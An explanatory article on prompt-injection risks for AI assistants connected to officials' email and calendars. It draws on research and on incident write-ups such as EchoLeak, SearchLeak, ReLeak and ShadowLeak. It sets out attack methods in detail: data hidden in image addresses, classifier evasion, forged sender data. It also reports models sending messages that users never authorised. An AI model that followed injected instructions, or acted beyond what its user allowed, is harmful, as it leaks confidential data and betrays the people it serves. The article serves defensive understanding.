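# Security of AI assistants with access to officials' inboxes and calendars

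## What is an AI assistant with access to an official's inbox and calendar?

An AI assistant is a language model that can read a person's accounts and, in some set-ups, act in them. For example, a user can ask it to find a hotel booking in her email, and perhaps also to change the dates and tell the hotel. Consumer products of this kind multiplied during 2026. AsiaOne's *Thinking of using a personal AI agent?* (2026) lists Dots, Hermes, Muse, Grok Bot and OpenClaw. Meta's Muse prompts users to link their email and calendar when they first open the app, according to The Korea Daily's *AI Personal Agents* (2026). Governments are building their own versions too. The Straits Times' *S'pore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers* reports that every government employee in Singapore should eventually get a digital assistant.

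Like other users, ministers and diplomats want these tools because they have too much mail and too little time, but they have more to lose. An outsider who can write to the official may be able to influence the assistant through what it reads. The provider (the company that runs the model, or the service between the model and the mailbox) also handles correspondence that used to stay between the official and the ministry.

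### The parts and how they work together

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, a few characters at a time. Training gives it general knowledge but not the contents of this morning's email. Any information it needs about its user's affairs has to be in the context window, which is the text it works from when it answers. That text includes the user's request, standing instructions from the provider, the conversation so far, and any documents that other software has fetched.

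The window has a maximum size, and ten years of correspondence will not fit. The software therefore uses retrieval, a search that picks out a few items likely to be relevant to the request and copies them into the window. Some searches match keywords. Others convert each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software then looks for the stored items whose lists are closest to the request's. This kind of search can find a message about "the envoy" when the user asked about "the ambassador".

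A model on its own can only write text. To search a mailbox, it writes a tool call, a short structured request that names a function, such as mail search, and gives details like a name and a range of dates. Ordinary software around the model recognises the request, carries it out, and adds the result to the context window. The model then runs again on the longer text and produces either another tool call or an answer. One question can set off many of these rounds, and the user usually sees only the final answer.

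A connector is the software that links the assistant to the mailbox, calendar or file store. It uses an access token, a digital key that lets it use the account without the password. The user typically creates the token by pressing "allow" on a consent screen, which grants particular permissions, such as reading mail, sending mail or editing the calendar. These permissions matter more than anything the user types later. If the token allows sending, the mail server will accept a message from the assistant even when the user has told it to "only summarise", because that instruction goes only to the model.

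Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, objects to giving AI agents this kind of access. She told Fortune in *AI agents are an existential threat to secure messaging* (2025) that an agent does its work "by accessing many sources of data", and she considers that access itself a way in for attackers. In TechRadar's *Agentic AI has "profound" issues with security and privacy, Signal President says*, she said the data would "almost certainly" go to a cloud server for processing. Some people run small models on their own machines, but the most capable models run on a provider's servers, which receive everything in the context window with the request.

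### Three levels of access

Assistants differ in what they can do without asking. A read-only assistant can search and summarise mail and check the calendar, but it can't change anything in the account. One that drafts for approval also writes replies and proposes meeting times, then leaves them for a person to send. Other assistants send messages or schedule meetings on their own, and the user may find out later or not at all.

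A mistake can do more harm when an assistant can act as well as answer questions. A user can ignore a chatbot's poor recommendation, as The Straits Times' *Your own personal AI agent. What could possibly go wrong?* (2026) points out, but an assistant might send an email or disclose something sensitive before its user notices. Giving an assistant access to read messages also carries risks. An official who goes into a meeting with a brief that omits the one message that mattered is worse off than if she knew she had read nothing.

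The levels are also less distinct in practice. An assistant that can schedule meetings with outsiders can also send them text, because every guest receives the invitation's title and notes. And a product described as a drafting tool may have a token that allows sending, in which case only the product's own software prevents it from sending a draft.

### One request in a deputy foreign minister's office

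A hypothetical deputy foreign minister has a private secretary, a diary secretary, an unclassified ministry mailbox, a calendar and a shared folder. Her office has given an assistant permission to read the mailbox, calendar and folder, and to draft replies for approval. On Tuesday evening she types, "prepare me for Thursday's meeting with the ambassador".

At this point the context window holds the provider's instructions, a list of available tools, the date and her sentence. Nothing in it identifies the ambassador, so the model writes a tool call for Thursday's calendar. The connector returns an entry for ten o'clock with the ambassador's name and the subject, fishing rights. The model uses those details to search for recent mail that mentions the ambassador or the fisheries talks, then for files in the shared folder, and finally for a web page about the ambassador's career. By the time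 it writes the brief, it has read eight items.

| Item read | Who could have written the text in it |
|---|---|
| Calendar entry for Thursday | The embassy, which sent the invitation and filled in the title and notes |
| Email confirming who will attend | An embassy secretary |
| Agenda attached to that email | Anyone at the embassy, or whoever gave them the file |
| Email thread about the last round of talks | Ministry colleagues, and officials from the other side whose replies remain quoted further down |
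| Briefing note in the shared folder | The ministry's desk officer, who pasted in paragraphs from the press |
| Newsletter that mentions the talks | A fishing industry association |
| Request for comment "ahead of Thursday" | A stranger who describes himself as a journalist |
| Web profile of the ambassador | The site's editors, and anyone who can edit or comment on the page |

The resulting page is useful, and nothing has gone wrong. It covers the ambassador's background, the state of the talks and the points likely to come up, and notes that a journalist is waiting for a reply. But ministry staff wrote only parts of two of the eight items, and outsiders wrote the rest. The assistant retrieved the supposed journalist's message because it mentioned the ambassador and Thursday, and he could have read about both in a newspaper. This kind of retrieval selects items by their relevance to the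 request, and a stranger's message can be as relevant as the desk officer's.

A private secretary preparing the same brief would read much the same material, but she would also know which of these people she works for. If the journalist's email told her to forward the briefing note, she would refuse or call security. A model is less certain to refuse. An attack called indirect prompt injection exploits this weakness. An outsider puts text in something the assistant reads, and the text changes what the assistant does. Singapore's authorities had this difference in mind in November 2026 when they told the public that "you cannot treat them like human assistants", in an advisory quoted by CNA's *Singapore authorities warn of privacy, security risks from personal AI agents* (2026).

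### What sets an official's account apart

Hearing from outsiders is a much larger part of a deputy foreign minister's job than of most employees' jobs. Embassies, companies, campaigners, reporters and citizens all have reasons to write to her, and her address probably follows the ministry's standard pattern, which would make it easy to guess. If her office blocked unknown senders, it would soon miss something important.

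Her mailbox also holds other people's secrets. A foreign counterpart may have written frankly about his own prime minister. A colleague may have explained a medical absence, or an exile may have asked for help with a visa and named relatives still in their home country. These people trusted her with the information but had no say in whether an assistant should read it, and a leak could hurt them more than it hurts her.

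The calendar is also sensitive, because it shows where the official will be, when and with whom. Even if the entries have vague titles, four meetings with the same ambassador in a fortnight suggest a negotiation that neither government has announced.

The deputy minister's messages also carry more weight than an ordinary employee's. If an ordinary employee's assistant mistakenly writes "agreed", the company may be briefly embarrassed. If the deputy minister's assistant sends the same word to an embassy that has just proposed a wording, the embassy may treat it as her government's position, and withdrawing it will have diplomatic consequences. The accounts of a bank's chief executive or a newspaper editor share some of these features, but few accounts have all of them.

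The assistants discussed here work on unclassified mail and calendars, and sometimes on personal accounts, which also carry official business. Classified material is mostly a separate matter, because governments keep it on their own networks, away from the ordinary internet, and can install AI there. Singapore has done so on an "air-gapped" cloud, one with no outside connection, as GovInsider's *Singapore government first in Asia to deploy agentic AI* describes. Singapore lets political office holders discuss work on their personal devices, but not classified information, according to minister Josephine Teo's written parliamentary answer, *Communications on official matters on personal mobile devices*. The country's digital ministry, MDDI, also bars public officers from entering sensitive or classified information into AI systems it has not approved. Rules like these keep out the most sensitive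 material if people follow them, but assistants can still read travel plans, draft speeches and records of who is talking to whom.

### The assistant that Singapore's foreign minister built

At least one senior official's use of such an assistant is well documented. Vivian Balakrishnan, Singapore's foreign minister and a retired eye surgeon, described his to a conference of software engineers on 16 May 2026, in *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Speech at AI Engineer Singapore*. He had started it about three months earlier. That month he was visiting 12 countries and expected to meet hundreds of people, and he wanted facts about them and their countries wherever he was. By May he relied on the assistant so much that he had "not dared to switch it off". He had put his design notes online by late April as *NanoClaw*.

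The assistant runs on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer about the size of a bank card, with eight gigabytes of memory. Balakrishnan sends it text or voice messages over WhatsApp. A program on the Pi, whisper.cpp, transcribes the voice messages. NanoClaw, the software that coordinates the system, passes each message to an agent that uses Claude, Anthropic's language model. Before Claude answers, the system uses the message to search a store of facts extracted from speeches, articles and conversations, and inserts the closest matches into the context window. This is retrieval as described above, except that it happens for every message, without a tool call. The system also puts the facts into wiki pages that Balakrishnan can read on his phone and correct.

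In the speech, he mentioned WhatsApp but no mailbox or calendar. The design notes list WhatsApp, Gmail (marked "read + send") and a web interface as active, with Telegram, Slack and Discord available as add-ons. They list no calendar connector or ministry account, so the assistant appears to have no direct route into the foreign ministry's own systems. However, it can send mail from a Gmail account, and the notes include no approval step before a message goes out.

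Balakrishnan first considered OpenClaw, a better-known program. The Austrian engineer Peter Steinberger launched it in November 2025, according to the trade outlet People Matters. It runs on the user's computer and works through a language model. With permission, it can read email, open a calendar, create files, browse the internet and send text messages, according to a set-up guide from the computer maker Raspberry Pi. Singapore's regulators have warned about OpenClaw. Digital Watch's *Singapore warns of cybersecurity risks from autonomous AI agents* summarises the Cyber Security Agency's advice, which includes least privilege (giving the program only the access its task needs) and human approval. Balakrishnan told the engineers that, given his job, OpenClaw "was not practical because security was an issue".

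He said he preferred NanoClaw because its code is short enough for him to read and more or less understand, and because it runs its agents in containers. A container is a form of sandbox that limits which files, networks and functions a program can reach. As a surgeon, he assumes that things will go wrong, and he wants them "to break within barriers".

Figures from NanoCo, the company that maintains NanoClaw, partly support the first reason. NanoCo counts about 29,300 lines of code in NanoClaw and 434,453 in OpenClaw, nearly fifteen times as many. NanoClaw draws directly on 12 outside software packages, and OpenClaw on 70. NanoCo has an interest in the comparison, and its figures describe a later version than the one Balakrishnan first installed. They also cover only the coordinating program, not the WhatsApp link, the fact store or Claude itself. Nobody can work out what a language model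 will do by reading through it in an afternoon.

The containers make a real difference. NanoCo describes OpenClaw's security as "application-level checks", meaning that the program enforces its own limits, so a flaw in the program can defeat them. With a container, the operating system enforces the limits. If Balakrishnan's agent tried to open a folder outside its container, the operating system would block it regardless of what the model had written. Another component holds the account keys and adds them to outgoing requests, so the agent never sees them and cannot leak them. Neither measure does much to stop an agent from misusing access it legitimately has. An agent with permission to send from Gmail can still send the wrong thing to the wrong person.

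Balakrishnan's other precaution was to limit what the system stores. He told the conference that an intruder would get his phone number and some summaries of foreign policy, since he puts in only what is already public. This may be the best protection, because it works even if every other defense fails. But his claim is hard to reconcile with his design notes, where he explains that he runs the search software locally because the store holds "personal and policy-sensitive content", and the voice software locally because voice notes contain private conversations. He may have cleared out the store between April and May, or he may have been speaking loosely on stage. Either way, it is difficult to limit a connected mailbox to public material, since other people decide what arrives in it. Running the search locally also doesn't keep all the data local, because the facts it finds go into Claude's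 context window and from there to a provider's servers.

CNA's *Singapore to push for deeper ASEAN integration, wider partnerships as bloc chair* (2026) reported that by October he was warning publicly about the risks of increasingly autonomous agents. His own notes include one control aimed at outsiders, an optional list of approved senders for each chat. In strict mode, the system discards messages from anyone else. In the looser mode, it keeps them for context but does not let them start the agent, so the model may still read a stranger's message the next time the minister starts it.

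## Why does an assistant follow instructions written in an email?

A model reads a stranger's email as text in the same context window as everything else, with no separate channel for instructions. It responds to wording, layout and some labels, which don't reliably show who is entitled to ask for what.

### Indirect prompt injection and its relatives

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts text in something the assistant reads. Suppose the man who described himself as a journalist had added a paragraph to his email asking for the ministry's briefing note on fishing rights. When the deputy foreign minister asks for her Thursday brief, the assistant retrieves his email along with her other emails. If it has permission to send mail, it might write her brief and also send him the note. He could get the note without ever having access to her assistant, and she may not see his request.

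In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing the prompt. For example, a visitor to a ministry's website might write a message that gets the chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions.

Jailbreaking is an attempt to get past the safety rules trained into a model, perhaps to obtain instructions for making a weapon. The software developer Simon Willison, who popularised the term "prompt injection" in 2022, has complained that people confuse the two, and he titled a post *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (Willison, 2024). His definition of prompt injection, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, requires an application that joins a developer's trusted instructions to somebody else's untrusted text. The attacker doesn't have to ask for anything forbidden, and a model has no general reason to refuse ordinary office work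 such as sending a briefing note.

Phishing deceives a person into clicking a link or giving up a password. Prompt injection targets the assistant, so training staff to spot suspicious emails does little to stop it. An attacker can also combine the two by getting the assistant to recommend a fraudulent link, which the user may trust more than one in an unsolicited email.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the assistant will read. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker would type the instructions in directly. The team built a test assistant that could search the web, read and send email, and look up contacts, using prepared content instead of real accounts. They also planted text in web pages and had Microsoft's Bing Chat read them. The planted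 text steered both systems, and Bing Chat followed some instructions from a page that it would have blocked if a user had typed them. These were demonstrations on the models of early 2023, and the team did not measure how often the attack worked. They identified email as an especially direct way in, because the attacker can send the text to a chosen target instead of waiting for her to visit a page.

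### One sequence of text

The model receives everything in the context window as one sequence. The software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The word "confirm" starts out as the same list whether the deputy minister wrote it or the embassy did. The model processes the whole sequence together, and any part can affect how it responds to the rest. It has to work this way to be useful, since a summary of an email must depend on what the email says.

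The software marks where the user's turn begins and where a tool's output starts. These markers began as a formatting trick. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that an early model given "What is 1+1?" might have replied "What is 2+2?" because it was just continuing the text. Users found that they got answers if they labelled the turns by hand. Developers later replaced these labels with special markers that only the software can insert.

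Developers now also use the markers to rank sources by authority. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) describes this ranking, with the provider's instructions first, then the user's, then anything in third-party content. An email may supply facts and guide how the assistant does a task, but it may not override what the user and the provider have asked for.

However, the model learns this ranking from examples, and nothing forces it to follow the ranking. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls labels and written warnings useful, but finds that they "do not create a hard security boundary". Ordinary computers do have such boundaries. An operating system can mark an area of memory as data, and the processor will then not run anything stored there. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes looking for a similar boundary for language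 models, but treats this as an open research problem that may have no solution.

### The confused deputy

Part of this problem is much older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, and choose a file for its debugging notes. The compiler also had permission to write in one of the company's directories, because it kept usage statistics there. One customer chose the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records with its notes.

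Hardy writes that the compiler "serves two masters". It had one set of permissions from the customer and another from the company, and it couldn't tell the operating system which set to use. Hardy's remedy was to make the customer hand over the permission to write to a file along with the file's name. A customer can't hand over a permission he doesn't have, so he can't trick the compiler into writing to a file that he couldn't write to himself.

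An assistant with a mailbox is in much the same position as the compiler. The supposed journalist can't open the ministry's shared folder, but he can email an assistant that can. Hardy's remedy is harder to apply here. The compiler's code handled the company's statistics and the customer's notes in separate steps, so a programmer could attach the right permission to each. A model's tool call contains no record of whose words led to it.

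### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Many security specialists compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an attack on websites that dates from the 1990s. SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. A vulnerable website pastes whatever a visitor types into a form, such as a name, into a query. If an attacker types SQL instead of a name, the database runs it. Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query, which they write in advance with a slot for the name. The database treats anything in that slot as a value, even if it is written as a command.

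In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, its technical director for platforms research, writes that the fix for SQL injection works because databases handle commands and values differently. In a language model there is "only ever 'next token'", because all it does is predict the next piece of text from the text so far. Developers therefore can't put an email in a separate input that guarantees the model will treat it only as information. They can mark the email as data, train the model to give it less weight or scan it for known attacks, but all of these try to add a distinction that the model itself doesn't make.

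David C therefore thinks there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers fixed SQL injection. He prefers Hardy's comparison and calls models "inherently confusable" deputies. In his view, anyone designing such a system should work out the worst an attacker could do with direct access to its tools. If the organisation can't tolerate the risk that remains after other precautions, it may be better not to use a language model for the job. He also worries about timing, because SQL injection peaked around 2010, after countless websites had come to depend on databases, and it took a decade of breaches before safer habits became normal.

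Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn this kind of argument into a proof. Part of it concerns an ideal detector that has to tell trusted text from untrusted text using only the numbers inside the model. If the two kinds are equally common, the detector's lowest possible error rate is:

½ × (1 − TV)

TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the two sets of numbers are. It is 0 if they follow the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. With a TV of 0.9, even the ideal detector is wrong 5% of the time, and it can be perfect only if there is no overlap. The numbers for single words are certain to overlap, because ministers and strangers use the same vocabulary. But the model then adjusts each word's numbers to fit its context, and Pant and colleagues assume without proof that the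 adjusted numbers also overlap. Their result is therefore narrower than the word "inseparability" suggests. It also rules out only a guarantee that the model will never fail, and a model without that guarantee could still fail very rarely.

### What the labels do inside a model

Ye and colleagues measured something close to this overlap. They took passages of ordinary web text and put each one under five labels in turn: system instructions, user, the model's own reasoning, the model's reply, and tool output. They recorded the model's internal numbers for each version, then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from those numbers. Because the passages were identical under every label, the probe could learn only how the labels changed the numbers.

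The team then used probes on 200 real conversations in four models. When the users' messages had their proper label, the probe gave a high probability that they were user text, as high as 99.7% in one model. The researchers then put the same messages under the label for tool output, which is how a retrieved email reaches an assistant. The probability stayed between 76% and 88%, when it should have dropped to about zero if the label alone determined it. This means the models represent text written the way users write much like text from the user, even when it is labelled as something else.

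This also seems to affect what assistants do. In another test, an agent had to summarise web pages that contained a request to send out a private file. The researchers kept the request the same but varied the text around it in 212 ways. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent sent the file 2% of the time when the probe rated the request least like user text, and 70% of the time when it rated it most like user text. The surrounding text might have influenced the agent in other ways too, so the experiment doesn't prove that the confusion over labels caused every failure. But the link held even among wordings of the same general type.

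The provider's own rules are affected too. The later text appeared in the sequence, the less the probe rated it as system instructions, and adding the proper labels made no difference. This may be why models tend to neglect the later parts of long rulebooks.

Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model could resist an injection. It could identify the text as coming from a tool, which would protect it however the attacker phrased the request, or it could match the text to attacks seen in training, which would fail against a new phrasing. They conclude that current models mostly do the second. If so, a model could do well on a test of known attacks and still fail when someone who has studied the deputy minister's correspondence writes a new one. Training the model to be more suspicious could also make it less useful to her, because a model that treats every request to send a file as suspect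 will treat her requests the same way. The team probed only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set by training), so larger models may distinguish the sources better.

### An email that may or may not be an attack

Legitimate emails are full of requests, and a good assistant should act on some of them, as *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) points out. Sahar Abdelnabi, who worked with Greshake on the 2023 paper, now considers it too simple to describe the attack as an instruction that doesn't belong in an email, which is how this section has described it so far.

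Suppose the deputy minister is about to fly abroad for the next round of talks. An email signed by the host government's protocol office says a car will meet her and asks her office to confirm her arrival time. The same email could call for different responses, depending on what she has asked the assistant to do and who really sent it. If she has told the assistant to "handle the arrangements for the trip", it should reply. If she has asked only for a summary of her mail, it should mention the request and leave the reply to her. If the sender is really someone else trying to find out when she will walk out of the terminal, it shouldn't reply at all.

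To explain the difference, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian use contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Under this theory, whether it is proper to pass on information depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and on what terms it is shared. An arrival time can go to the protocol office for the purpose of sending a car, but that doesn't make it public. Their argument that no assistant can always get this right runs roughly as follows:

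1. A useful assistant must sometimes act on what outsiders write. If it ignored every request in an email, it couldn't arrange the car.
2. Whether an action is right depends on facts outside the email, including who really sent it and what the user has agreed to.
3. The assistant can check some of these facts, but not all of them.
4. An attacker can write the same email that a genuine sender would write, without contradicting anything the assistant has checked.
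5. The assistant then has exactly the same information in both cases, so it is equally likely to act in both.

If the assistant replies to such an email with probability *p*, it falls for the forgery with probability *p* and ignores the real protocol office with probability 1 − *p*, so the two error rates always add up to 1. An assistant that answers 90% of these emails will answer 90% of the perfect forgeries, and one that answers only 10% will usually leave the minister without a car. A more intelligent model would do no better, because the information it needs to tell the two apart isn't in the context window.

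The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it matters only if an office receives such indistinguishable emails. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that they haven't proved this for every deployment, which is why their title includes "may". In the arrival-time case, the assistant can't tell the two apart from the email alone. It can if the host ministry signs its messages cryptographically, or if the private secretary phones the protocol office on a number she already has. The phone call would work even if an intruder had taken over the protocol office's mailbox, but a signature might not.

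The two errors also differ in how much harm they do. Waiting for a taxi is a nuisance, but a leaked arrival time could put the deputy minister in danger. Her office might reasonably accept many unanswered emails to prevent one leak.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested an easier skill, noticing what the user has allowed. They used 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed only in whether one clause claimed that the assistant already had authority to reply. Two filters from Meta that looked only at the emails did about as well as chance at telling the versions apart. The researchers then gave the emails to an assistant built on Meta's Llama 3.3, whose user had asked only for something like a summary. It replied to 54.0% of the emails that made the false claim and 49.8% of the others.

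The false claim therefore made little difference. Most of the time, the model failed to notice that the user hadn't asked for any replies. This was a failure of ordinary judgment that better models might avoid, not the unavoidable dilemma in the proof.

### Do training and outside limits answer the argument?

Developers can reasonably reply that nobody needs a guarantee, since people still use email even though spam filters let some spam through. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that training models to rank their sources reduces the risk without eliminating it. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried 935 existing instruction attacks on an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with no added defenses, and only 0.2% succeeded.

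A low success rate for existing attacks is less reassuring for a foreign ministry, whose opponents may include intelligence services with time to write new ones. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" and expected adversaries to devote substantial resources to it. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, quotes him and adds that in security "99% is a failing grade", since a determined attacker will look for the remaining 1%. Training a model to resist injections can also backfire. In the test with paired emails, a version of Llama trained this way did worse than the original, sending unrequested replies to more than 85% of the emails. Training also cannot enable a model to verify who wrote the request for an arrival time.

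Limits that other software enforces are a better defense because they don't depend on the model's judgment. Pant and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover systems in which a separate program decides whether to allow a tool call. The deputy minister's mail system could, for instance, block any reply about travel unless her private secretary has approved the recipient's address. This would block replies to a stranger, however convincing his email, but also to a genuine protocol officer writing from a new address.

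Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that such checks help. But they argue that each check covers only some situations, while attackers can keep inventing new ones, so an assistant that acts entirely on its own will always have to trade safety against usefulness. Their argument does not cover assistants that act only partly on their own.

Clear instructions from the user also help. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested 100 scenarios with no attacker, in which a colleague asked by email for a task the user had authorised and a message to an outsider that she had not. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of the scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside messages needed her approval, the rate fell to zero for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and to 12% for GPT-5.2. However, this requirement was still only an instruction, which a model can fail to follow.

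### False data instead of false instructions

An attacker doesn't always need to give the assistant an instruction. In a retrieved email, the mail service supplies the sender's address, while the sender writes the subject and the body. Choi and colleagues found that text in the body can cause a model to mistake part of the body for a separate message from someone else. They call this agent data injection. The mail service still has the correct sender on file.

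Suppose the deputy minister has told her assistant to accept travel changes only from the protocol office. A stranger then sends an email that leads the model to see a second message, apparently from that office, giving a new pick-up point. Following her rule, the assistant puts the new location in her calendar. This is worse than an ordinary lie because the attack corrupts the information the assistant would use to check the change. If the stranger had written under his own name that the pick-up point had moved, the assistant could have seen who sent the message and ignored it.

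Defenses against injected instructions mostly miss false-data attacks, because these contain no suspicious command and the assistant keeps working on the user's task. In tests by Choi and colleagues, a filter that caught 326 of the 935 instruction attacks caught none of the 108 false-data attacks. Another safeguard compared the agent's actions with the user's request. It allowed 94 of the 108 and flagged the other 14 for human review, but gave the right reason only once. Asking the user for approval didn't reliably help either. In demonstrations with coding assistants, the explanation on the screen relied on the same false data, so the action looked reasonable.

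Without added defenses, the false-data attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against the GPT-5.2 agent that had resisted nearly all the instruction attacks. The researchers used simulated accounts and assumed that the attacker knew how the assistant's software lays out its records. This assumption is often realistic, since anyone can inspect open-source software or run a copy of a commercial product and watch what it does.

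The attack can still succeed when the mail service records the sender correctly, because the request sent to the calendar doesn't show which email the new pick-up point came from. Of the defenses Choi and colleagues tested, only the strict version of CaMeL, a design that tracks where each piece of data came from, stopped all 108 attacks. It also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%.

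## What have researchers made mail and calendar assistants do?

Researchers have made commercial assistants leak private email, delete appointments and open the windows of a flat. Most of these attacks began with an ordinary email or calendar invitation. Providers had usually fixed the flaws before the public heard of them, but researchers then found similar ones, sometimes in the same product.

### The lethal trifecta

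An attacker can steal data through an assistant that has access to private data, reads text the attacker can write, and has some way to send data out. Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta and, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, expects "the same exact security issue" in any system that has all three.

A mail assistant can hardly avoid the first two, because the mailbox is itself the private data and outsiders wrote most of what went into the deputy foreign minister's brief.

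The third is easier to overlook. An assistant that sends email or invitations can obviously send data out, but one that only reads and summarises may be able to as well, because the software that displays its answers can load pictures from the web. A browser loads a picture by requesting its address from a server. The address can have extra text on the end, which whoever runs the server can read in its records. If an attacker who runs a server gets the assistant to write a picture address that ends in a private sentence, loading the picture sends the attacker that sentence. Web searches, link previews and tools that run code can make similar requests.

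A mail assistant needs access to private data and outsiders' messages to be useful, so providers have mostly tried to block the routes by which that data could leak. The best-known attacks on these products used a route the provider had missed.

### EchoLeak, from the email to the fix

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, can search the user's mailbox, stored files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chats, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security firm Aim Security, found that an outsider could extract some of this material by sending one email. They called the attack EchoLeak.

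Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, retrace the attack step by step. The attacker has no account at the organisation and no access to Copilot, and can only email an employee who occasionally uses it. Microsoft had three defences in place. A classifier, a program trained to sort text into categories, looked for injected instructions. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers. A browser rule allowed the page to load pictures only from approved sites.

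The email got past the classifier because the researchers worded it as an ordinary request to the employee and never mentioned AI.

For the attack to work, Copilot then had to retrieve the email when the employee asked it a question, and an attacker can't know what that question will be. Willison explains that the researchers covered several common office subjects in one message, so that many different questions would lead Copilot to retrieve it. The employee didn't have to open the email.

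The context window then held both the email and whatever private material Copilot had retrieved for the same question. The email contained instructions to pick out the most sensitive detail and put it in the web address of an image, so the attacker didn't need to know what the mailbox held. Copilot's filter should have removed the address, but it recognised only the usual way of writing one, and the researchers used a less common one.

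The browser rule did not stop the picture from loading, because the list of approved sites included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch content from other addresses. The browser requested the picture from Teams, Teams requested it from the attacker's server, and that request contained the private detail. The researchers had also included an instruction not to mention the email, so an employee would have seen a normal answer, perhaps with a broken picture in it.

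If someone had used EchoLeak against the deputy foreign minister, she would have asked about Thursday's meeting and received a usable brief, while the smallest fishing quota her government would accept might have ended up in the attacker's server logs. Her assistant couldn't send mail, but that wouldn't have protected her. Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot couldn't send email on its own either, so EchoLeak worked on an effectively read-only assistant.

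Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim doesn't have to open a suspicious message or follow a link. She does still have to ask the assistant something, but that is little protection for an official who starts every morning with a summary of her inbox.

Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft had some remedies in place by April and finished the fix on its own servers in May. It published an advisory on 11 June, the day Aim Labs publicly described the attack. Microsoft said that customers didn't need to do anything and that it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack. By Reddy and Gujral's own timeline, the flaw stayed at least partly open for about four months, though they write of "emergency patches".

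Copilot later began to strip the rarer kinds of link and picture from outside email, which closed this route. Microsoft also reportedly gave customers an option to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations. This protects more broadly because it removes one part of the trifecta, but a foreign ministry, which depends on outside mail, would struggle to use it.

Aim Labs called EchoLeak the first zero-click vulnerability in an AI system. Willison was less impressed because he had already seen the same kind of data theft in a dozen products. In the version he calls familiar, however, the user had to click a link that the assistant had written, while EchoLeak required no click. Reddy and Gujral go further and call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a working product. That wording is too strong, because nobody is known to have used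 the attack outside a laboratory.

### Through an image address

In June 2026, after the repair to Copilot, the data-security firm Varonis published another attack of this kind, SearchLeak, on Copilot's enterprise search. In *Hackers turn Microsoft 365 Copilot into a one-click data theft tool*, Fadilpašić (2026) urged customers to patch and reported that the attack chained three flaws together.

The SearchLeak attack required the user to click one link. According to ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026), the link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so anti-phishing software might not have caught it. The link contained instructions for Copilot, and the attack also exploited a timing flaw in how the page displayed results. An attacker could get emails, files in SharePoint and OneDrive, and one-time login codes. The codes are especially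 worrying because someone who already had an official's password could use a fresh code to log in to the account, instead of stealing its contents piece by piece.

The EchoLeak team, which had become Cato AI Labs after Cato Networks bought Aim Security, returned to Copilot that summer. On 3 December 2026, Simonovich (2026) published three more zero-click attack chains against Microsoft 365 Copilot in *ReLeak*, each starting with an email that the victim didn't have to open. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* explains that Copilot wouldn't carry out blunt commands, but the researchers could get it to follow instructions that looked like legitimate requests. A similar technique had worked in EchoLeak almost two years earlier.

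In one of the chains, Copilot again put private data in the address of a picture. Bing, Microsoft's search engine, then fetched the picture, as Teams had done in EchoLeak. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, points out that SearchLeak had used a similar route through Bing. Cato reported its chains to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August, so within about ten weeks of SearchLeak's publication, researchers had a version that needed no click.

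In both EchoLeak and this chain, the user's browser contacts a Microsoft service, which then contacts the attacker. A list of approved sites can't prevent this if any site on it forwards requests elsewhere. Large providers run many services, and most of the teams that built them weren't thinking about what an AI assistant might write in a web address.

### Through the provider's own servers

Some attacks don't involve the user's browser. In September 2025 the security firm Radware described ShadowLeak, an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that spends several minutes gathering material and then writes a report. Users could connect Deep Research to Gmail. Radware's researchers sent an email with hidden instructions to a test account. When the user asked Deep Research to go through her mail, it collected personal details from other messages and opened a web address that contained them.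 Radware had reported the flaw in June, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

The request to the attacker's server came from OpenAI's computers, so a ministry monitoring the traffic leaving its own network would not have seen it. Its security staff might have noticed the odd address if an official's laptop had made the request.

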